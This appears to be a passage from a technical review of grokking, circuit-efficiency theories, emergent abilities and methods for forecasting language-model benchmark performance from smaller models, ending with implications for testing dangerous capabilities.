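The delay depends on how fast each circuit learns, as well as on efficiency. Varma and colleagues built a simple model in which the strength of each circuit is the product of two weights, as in the two-weight network described earlier. The model reproduced grokking when the general circuit started with much smaller weights, so that it grew late and then displaced the memorising one. When both circuits learned equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss. When the general circuit was less efficient than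 the memorising one, test loss never fell.

Varma and colleagues tested the theory on transformers trained to add modulo 113. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while networks that used the general circuit did not. The researchers also predicted that a network could lose the general rule. To test this, they took networks with perfect test accuracy and continued training them on a small part of the same data. Below a certain dataset size, test accuracy fell almost to zero, and that size hardly depended on the strength of weight decay.

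This result, which they call ungrokking, is the best evidence for the theory. If training had found the general solution by chance and then stayed there, accuracy should not have collapsed, because the smaller dataset contained nothing that contradicted the rule. They also trained networks near the critical dataset size to look for ones that settle on a mixture of the two circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly ended with partial test accuracy, but the theory allows this outcome and does not require it.

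The main gap in the theory is its reliance on weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does, which would explain why grokking takes longer without weight decay.

### Rival explanations of the delay

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay to the size of the network's weights. In their account, test loss is low only when the weights are within a middle range of sizes. A network that starts with larger weights fits the training data quickly, but its weights take a long time to shrink into that range. By controlling the size of the starting weights, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic.

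Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to a shift from lazy to rich training. In lazy training, the network's features, the quantities it computes from the input, hardly change, so it behaves like a linear model built on random features. In rich training, it learns new features. Kumar and colleagues argue that grokking occurs when training starts out lazy, the initial features are poorly suited to the task, and there is enough data to generalise eventually but not enough for training and test loss to fall together. *Position* treats grokking as a case of badly chosen starting weights, since making those weights smaller relative to the target removes the delay.

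This theory explains why the general solution arrives late, and it can be compatible with circuit efficiency, which explains why that solution prevails. But neither feature learning nor memorisation seems necessary for every delay. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which has no features to learn. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a linear network that could not memorise its noisy data, yet the gap between its training and test error still closed late and abruptly. The paper suggests that "grokking" may cover several mechanisms.

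Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare memorising to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes glass, a disordered state that slowly settles into a more stable one. To test the analogy on one-layer transformers doing arithmetic modulo 67, they used a version of the Wang–Landau method described earlier to estimate how much of weight space gives each combination of training loss and test accuracy.

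At low training loss, networks that generalise filled far more of the space than networks that only memorise. This supports the volume hypothesis on these tasks, but it also shows that training can spend a long time in an untypical part of the space. Before grokking, gradient descent does much worse than random sampling, the reverse of the result in the image experiments described earlier. Zhang and colleagues also found no bottleneck of rare intermediate states between memorising and generalising networks. Such a bottleneck would be expected if grokking were a first-order phase transition, like water freezing, as an earlier theory had proposed.

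They then built an optimiser, WanD, that almost eliminated the delay on modular addition and took about as long as AdamW, the usual combination of Adam and weight decay. WanD often found general solutions with large weights, so shrinking the weights cannot be the only route to generalisation. The evidence against a bottleneck is less conclusive, because the estimated volumes depend on the limits that Zhang and colleagues placed on the weights, and a map with two coordinates could fail to show obstacles in a space with many thousands of dimensions.

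### How size changes the competition

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, found that larger networks need less data for the general circuit to prevail over memorising, even though they can store more examples. Transformers of width 32 trained to add modulo 113 needed about 4,000 examples to reach near-perfect test accuracy, while those of width 64 needed about 3,000. Huang and colleagues measured this relation but did not explain it.

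Together, the two trends can make test accuracy rise, fall and rise again as networks get larger. With 2,600 examples, the smallest networks could not memorise everything and learned part of the rule. Networks with widths from 24 to 40 memorised all the examples but got almost no new sums right, and accuracy partly recovered at greater widths. With 4,000 or 5,000 examples, accuracy rose steadily with size. The dip is a form of double descent that occurred even though none of the labels were wrong.

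Huang and colleagues also produced a jump in accuracy across network sizes. They mixed 3,000 addition examples with at least as many subtraction examples with random answers, which a network can only memorise. Test accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the networks were about 1,570 times larger than those that could learn addition alone. They suggest that language models may similarly have to store many facts before they have room for general rules. When they gave the two tasks separate parameters, networks learned addition at a smaller size, which supports this explanation. However, the networks trained on the mixture succeeded near the top of the range of sizes tested, depth and width both varied, and the plotted scores are the best of only three runs.

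In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on half of all divisions modulo a prime number, with ten seeds per size. The smallest networks could not learn the task. Somewhat larger ones generalised immediately, and only those above a second size threshold memorised first and generalised later.

Capacity alone did not determine this threshold, since networks with more capacity than the data required could still generalise without a delay. For the prime 113, Song and Ye estimate that about 55,000 parameters are enough to store the 6,328 training examples. They measured how long networks of each size took to fit random labels and how long they took to generalise on the real task. Larger networks did both faster, but memorising sped up more. Grokking began near the size at which memorising became faster than generalising, typically about 32 per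 cent below it.

They fitted formulas to these times for primes up to 139 and predicted that for primes above roughly 168, no network would grok with every seed. They found five cases at 173, 181 and 191 but none at 193, 197 or 199, so the trend held but the exact boundary was wrong. Checking a prediction on new primes is a better test than fitting existing data. The results also show that a large network can improve suddenly and late on a task that a smaller one learns without delay.

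Estimates of how much size speeds up generalisation differ widely. Song and Ye's formula implies that ten times as many parameters cut the number of epochs by a factor of 13. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained multilayer perceptrons with 384 combinations of settings. Quadrupling the width, which gives roughly ten times the parameters, cut the number of steps by a factor of only 1.5, while doubling the data cut it by a factor of four. Kataria tested just three widths. Song and Ye included networks barely large enough for the task, which may have steepened their trend.

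Kataria also found that almost every network generalised under strong weight decay, but fewer than 60 per cent did under the weakest setting. Kataria conjectures that weak weight decay leaves networks stuck with the memorised solution. But all runs ended by step 150,000, so some networks may just have needed more training, as Varma and colleagues' theory would suggest.

A wider network does not necessarily learn the same solution as a narrow one. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that one measure of the complexity of trained networks grew in proportion to width, even though networks of every width eventually generalised. By this measure, the wider networks had not just learned a small solution and left the extra neurons unused.

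### Searching for grokking in language models

Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, so they have no long period of perfect training accuracy during which they could learn a general rule. Researchers who look for grokking in pre-training have had to redefine it.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss was low and stable, and tested each checkpoint on mathematics, code and general knowledge after light fine-tuning. They report "local" grokking, in which scores on a group of questions rise after the loss on similar training passages has levelled off. The delay was longer for passages memorised later. They found no point at which the whole model grokked.

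The method Li and colleagues used makes some of these jumps hard to interpret. They grouped the test questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, so each group's score should rise at about that time whatever the cause. Low loss on a passage also doesn't necessarily mean the model has memorised it because, as they note, the loss can settle before the model has reached that passage in training.

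Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise the fine-tuning and the lack of a separate set of unseen examples. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens and tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. They separated test pairs whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from those whose phrase did not.

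For five of the six kinds of grammar that could be tested, accuracy reached 80 per cent earlier on phrases that had appeared in training than on phrases that had not. Splitting the phrases at random into groups of the same sizes rarely produced such a large lag. But phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, and random splits do not control for this. The lag may therefore reflect how often models see particular words rather than a switch from memorising phrases to applying a rule. Neither study found a sudden rise long after training accuracy became perfect, so grokking in the original sense has not been demonstrated in ordinary pre-training.

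### The same preference can give a gradual or a sudden change

Simplicity bias, whether measured by description length, weight size or volume, indicates which solution training favours. Whether the change to that solution is gradual or abrupt depends on other factors, including, in Varma and colleagues' model, how the weight-decay penalty grows as a network uses a circuit more strongly.

Suppose that the general circuit supplies a share g of the network's confidence and the memorising circuit supplies the rest. In a one-layer network, the squared weights grow with the square of the output. With 4,000 examples and the costs in the table above, the total cost is

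200g² + 400(1 − g)²

which is lowest when g is two-thirds. With 1,000 examples it is lowest at one-third. The best mixture therefore shifts gradually as data are added, although an all-or-nothing score on new sums could still jump when g passes one-half.

In a four-layer network, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 16, so the squared weights grow only with the square root of the output. The total cost is then

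200√g + 400√(1 − g)

An equal mixture has a weight penalty of 424, compared with 200 for the general circuit alone. The network with the lowest penalty now uses only one circuit, and it switches from the memorising circuit to the general one at 2,000 examples. Training favours small weights equally in both networks, but the best solution changes abruptly only in the second.

Intermediate solutions can also split a jump into smaller steps. Suppose a third circuit gets half of all new sums right and requires 60 units plus 0.04 per example. It requires the fewest units of the three circuits between 1,000 and 3,500 examples, so test accuracy can rise in two steps instead of one. With many such circuits, the rise could look smooth. Varma and colleagues say their explanation of sudden grokking relies on there being no intermediate circuits. They expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with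 a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds, so a language model could improve gradually even if training favours efficient solutions in the same way.

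## Forecasting task performance from smaller models

The mechanisms described so far differ in how well they would let a developer predict a larger model's performance before training it. If an all-or-nothing score hides steady progress, finer measurements on small models should make the later rise predictable. If a skill depends on a circuit that small networks have not formed, their scores may show no sign of it. If success depends on the random seed, a developer can at best forecast its probability. Forecasts therefore test these explanations. They have worked much better for tasks that models can already do a little than for tasks on which every model still scores at chance.

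### From compute to loss to accuracy

In a well-known early forecast, OpenAI predicted how GPT-4, released in 2023, would perform on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It fitted a power law to results from models trained with 1,000 times less compute, as *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) recounts. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself. The logarithm separates a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries from one that solves it once in 100, while on an ordinary scale both look close to zero. The average followed a smooth curve, although results on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale.

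Many later forecasts have used two stages. The developer fits one curve that predicts some kind of loss from training compute, and another that predicts accuracy from that loss. Meta used this method in 2024 for its Llama 3 models. It first predicted the loss on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, then used an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from that loss.

The method's weakness is that the second curve can magnify errors in the first, making the forecast least reliable where the score changes fastest. Suppose accuracy rises from 25 to 100 per cent along an S-shaped curve whose steepest slope is 150 points per nat. An error of 0.03 nats in the predicted loss then shifts the predicted accuracy by 4.5 points in the middle of the rise, but by only about a quarter of a point where accuracy is still 26 per cent.

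### A direct law for accuracy

Krajewski and colleagues leave out the intermediate loss. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fit

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. With four options, 40 per cent becomes 0.2.

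This is the curve that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo derived for exact match, with compute in place of parameters. It should therefore fit well if a network's outputs improve smoothly and the scoring rule produces the S shape, but a good fit does not prove that this is the reason. Krajewski and colleagues chose the formula because it matched their data, but offer no mechanism for it. The formula also fits multiple-choice tests, where probabilities do not multiply across the tokens of an answer.

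A second version of the law gives parameters N and training tokens D their own terms:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The table applies the published constants to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and to GSM8K, the maths word problems mentioned earlier. Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above.

| Parameters | Training tokens | ARC-Easy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 billion | 6.3 billion | 44% | under 0.1% |
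| 1 billion | 20 billion | 55% | 2% |
| 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 66% | 18% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 76% | 47% |

The same formula gives an almost straight line for ARC-Easy and a steep rise that looks like an emergent ability for GSM8K. The curves differ because the exponents are roughly twice as large for GSM8K.

Krajewski and colleagues used 130 training runs to test the direct law, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the constants to runs that used between 3×10^18 and 6×10^21 FLOP, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The error averaged 2.0 points across 12 benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ, another set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K.

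These errors are larger on the task where scores rise more. Based on the constants behind the table, 6.7 times more compute adds about 23 points on GSM8K and 7 on ARC-Easy over this range. The mean errors, 5.6 and 1.9 points, are each about a quarter of the corresponding gain. The forecasts are clearly better than assuming no change, but they cover less than a tenfold increase in compute.

A more flexible formula with six constants, which allows the curve to bend once, had a mean error of 2.5 points and did better than the direct law on half the benchmarks. The direct law assumes that accuracy eventually reaches 100 per cent, but mislabelled questions in some benchmarks may prevent this. When Krajewski and colleagues estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the error on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 1.5 to 0.2 points. On WebQS, a set of factual questions, the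 same change produced an implausible ceiling of 51 per cent, because no model in the fit had come close to a perfect score.

Both direct formulas gave more accurate predictions than the two-stage method. Averaged over benchmarks, the power law had an error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors building up from one stage to the next. That is probably part of the reason, but the two-stage curves also fitted the smaller models less well on average, so the choice of curve may matter too.

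The most important restriction is that Krajewski and colleagues fitted the power law only to runs that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. On the GSM8K curve in the table, models trained with less than about 3×10^20 FLOP score below 5 per cent. A developer whose largest model had used 10^20 FLOP would therefore have had no usable runs and could not have made a forecast. The law predicts how a score will rise once it is above chance, but not when it will first rise above chance.

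Compute alone is not enough to forecast task performance, because the same amount can leave a model at chance on a task or well above it, depending on the training text. Krajewski and colleagues trained their main models on a mixture of 75 per cent web text, 15 per cent code and 10 per cent mathematical reasoning. When they trained models only on C4, a collection of web pages, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance up to 6×10^21 FLOP, although the law still fitted eight other benchmarks well.

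### Tasks that do not follow a simple curve

The results look much less orderly over a wider range of tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores formed a straight line against a simple transformation of the pre-training loss, such as its exponential, on only 18 of the tasks (39 per cent).

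They sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups. In the first, scores changed direction as the loss fell. In the second, scores were too noisy to extrapolate, and in the third they showed no trend. The fourth group showed breakthroughs, where scores stayed flat and then rose. The fifth showed inverse scaling, where better language models do worse. The negated question about heat described earlier shows one way this can happen.

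Inverse scaling is a problem for any forecast based on loss, because a clear downward trend in small models' scores can reverse in a larger one. If scores fall from 40 to 30 to 20 per cent across three successively larger models, a fitted line predicts 10 per cent for the fourth. But the fourth may score 60 per cent if it learns to handle negation.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between training collections. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed to do much better than the RedPajama models at a given loss. A model trained on little code predicts code badly, so its curve shifts along the loss axis even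 though its HellaSwag answers stay the same. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training collection looked better.

Trends also sometimes differed between research groups. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second project, where three scaled differently. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one project and followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project, but only because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

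Several differences explain why Lourie and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion than Krajewski and colleagues:

- Krajewski and colleagues trained every model by one recipe and plotted scores against compute. Lourie and colleagues used models trained on several collections of text and plotted scores against loss.
- The 12 benchmarks in the first study are popular ones on which models of that size make progress. The 46 tasks include many from BIG-bench, some of which were chosen to be hard for language models.
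- Krajewski and colleagues discarded runs near chance, which removes the flat part of a breakthrough.
- Lourie and colleagues required a straight line. An S-shaped curve counts as a breakthrough by their standard, although the direct law can describe one. GSM8K in the table above would probably look like a breakthrough.

The two results are compatible. Within one training recipe, many scores become predictable once they rise above chance. The 39 per cent figure depends on the task list and on the standard for a good fit, so it is not an estimate of how many abilities are predictable in general. But it shows that a developer cannot assume a smooth trend for a new task without checking.

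### Predicting when a task leaves chance

Predicting when an ability will emerge is harder from models that all still perform at chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this a short way ahead in scale. Fine-tuning on examples of a task allows weaker models, which have higher loss, to perform above chance, and with more examples, even weaker models can do so. The researchers measured this shift in weak models and extrapolated to almost no examples, which is ordinary few-shot prompting.

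They describe a score as flat down to some loss E and rising in a straight line below it:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the score at chance, A is the slope, and E is the position of the bend, much like the loss threshold that Du and colleagues reported. Fine-tuning on D examples moves the bend according to

E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + c

where k, α and c are fitted constants. Suppose α is 1 and the bend lies at 2.2 nats with 10,000 examples, 2.1 with 1,000 and 2.0 with 100. Each tenfold cut in data lowers the bend by 0.1, so with the ten examples of a few-shot prompt it should lie at 1.9. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.95 could then predict that the task will leave chance soon, although that model still guesses when prompted.

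Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the curve to copies of the smallest model saved during training and checked it against the two larger models. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether a model can tell if sentences are grammatical. On all four, the predicted bend was within 0.1 nats of the actual one. The bend on MMLU and CommonsenseQA also appeared when the researchers scored the probability of the right answer, so all-or-nothing scoring had not caused it.

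They then removed the later copies of the small model to see how far ahead the method worked.

| Task | Compute of the first model above chance, relative to the most advanced model needed for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The 0.1-nat standard for success was generous. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would need about five times more compute to lower its loss by that much. That is as large as the longest lead in the table, so a vague forecast that the bend would come soon might sometimes have passed. Many of the predictions were much closer than 0.1 nats, which is better evidence that the method works. On GSM8K, however, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, and three of the small models used in the main test had in fact just passed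 the bend, with scores below 3 per cent.

A harder trial used the three Llama 2 models and APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. With prompting alone, the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 per cent of the problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that a model trained in the same way would start to perform above chance at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has trained that model, so the forecast is untested. The trial does show that fine-tuning also shifts the bend in the performance curve on a much harder task.

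Snell and colleagues do not know why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that further pre-training would have produced anyway, or it might bring out an ability that the network already has but does not use when prompted. The second explanation fits the image classifiers described earlier, which had learned to tell cars from trucks but did not use this ability until researchers retrained their last layer. If it is right, part of the sudden gain on such tasks comes from a model starting to use what it has already learned.

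The forecasts also came from a single training run. When models learn a skill with some random seeds but not others, a bend found in one run may not match the results of another.

### Using other developers' models

A developer can also forecast performance from models that others have already trained, instead of training a new series. In 2024, Ruan and others proposed observational scaling laws, which use the correlations among the scores of many model families. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few underlying factors can summarise most of the differences between them. The developer can then relate performance on a new task to these factors.

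*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied a related idea to about 7,000 models. Three factors accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in scores across six benchmarks, but only the first clearly rose with pre-training compute. For each benchmark, the paper also estimated the score that only 2 per cent of models with a given amount of compute exceed. This score closely followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute.

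They fitted the boundary to models from one period and compared it with models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 points of the intended 98 per cent. On difficult mathematics, newer models kept scoring above it. These tests covered only amounts of compute that both periods shared, so they show that the boundary lasts over time but not that it extends to larger models. The boundary also describes the best scores developers have achieved with a given amount of compute, so a particular model may score well below it. Base models trained with more compute often scored lower than smaller ones.

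Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, instead trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to make forecasts, using the published histories of 144 training runs. NeuNeu takes a model's accuracy during the first fifth of training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual words, and predicts accuracy for the rest of the run. Over 66 tasks its mean error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from loss, even though the curve used the true future loss.

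Most of the improvement came from the accuracy history and the flexible form of the forecaster, and only about a tenth came from the word probabilities. Even that small contribution suggests that averaging the loss discards some information about what a model is learning. NeuNeu's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, since its 80 per cent ranges contained 77.6 per cent of the true scores. Given the start of two runs, it correctly predicted which would finish better 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 63.7 per cent for the S-shaped curve.

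The average error makes every method look more accurate than it is, because 57 of the 66 tasks are subjects within MMLU, on which small models improve little. Always predicting a task's average score gave an error of 3.9 points on MMLU, compared with 3.6 for the S-shaped curve and 2.0 for NeuNeu. More importantly, NeuNeu solves a different problem from the other methods. It predicts the rest of a training run that has already used a fifth of its compute, rather than a large model's performance from small models. Its tests cover only tasks where a model chooses among fixed answers.

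### Trends for whole models

Forecasts look most reliable when they combine many tasks. When Krajewski and colleagues averaged ten benchmarks and applied the direct law to the average, the error on larger models was 1.2 points. Averaging cancels some of the noise in individual scores, but it also hides jumps that occur at different scales, just as the average loss hides the learning of individual skills in the quantization model.

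The smooth overall score hides differences between subjects. In the same models, the score on MMLU's sociology questions accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the overall MMLU score, but college chemistry accounted for only 40 per cent and global facts for 24. The weaker relationships partly reflect noise from short tests, but a forecaster who knew the overall score exactly would still know little about performance in those two subjects.

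The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, which maintains the index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. These models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year. Starting from the 137 points of OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, an increase of 14 points a year gives 161 in June 2026, the score that ProPakistani reported for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that month.

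The faster trend does not show that abilities respond abruptly to scale, because it tracks scores over time rather than against compute. The yearly gain is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute multiplied by the number of tenfold increases in a year, plus whatever better methods add. Suppose a score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase. If developers increase compute tenfold every year, the score rises by 10 points a year. If they start doing so every six months, it rises by 20 points a year, even though each tenfold increase still adds 10 points.

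Better methods can raise scores without any increase in model size. Zhang and colleagues estimated the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters at the beginning and end of their data. It rose from 3 to 94 per cent on difficult mathematics, and from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The number of parameters was the same at both dates, so the rise in mathematics does not show a threshold in model size, though someone who saw only the dates and scores could mistake it for one.

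### What this means for tests of dangerous abilities

A steady index is weak evidence that a particular dangerous ability will arrive gradually. If an index gave equal weight to 100 abilities, one of them could go from absent to perfect while the index moved by one point. A developer worried that a model could help with cyberattacks, for example, has to measure that ability directly.

A score at chance is also weak evidence of safety, since the direct law does not cover tasks in that range. The developer can learn more from the same model by letting it try each problem many times, by giving partial credit where that reflects real progress, and by fine-tuning it on the task. Fine-tuning gives some warning of what a larger model will do when merely prompted, and it shows what the present model could do for anyone able to fine-tune it.

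The method can forecast only two to four times ahead in compute, which is not enough if the next model will use ten times more. The developer would have to repeat the test on copies saved during the training run, starting no later than a quarter of the way through for the tasks that are easiest to predict and about halfway through for the hardest. Snell and colleagues contrast their fourfold lead with the thousandfold lead of the GPT-4 forecast, which concerned an ability that smaller models already had, and say that high-stakes cases may need a lead of that size. They also warn that fine-tuning on one task may reveal less about work that combines many skills, such as the work of an AI agent.

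How a developer uses a forecast should depend on how serious an error would be. The most likely date or size is a reasonable guide for a commercial feature, but the early end of the range matters more for a dangerous ability. If the APPS forecast had concerned a harmful skill, a developer should have begun close testing well before 250 billion parameters rather than waiting until 325 billion.
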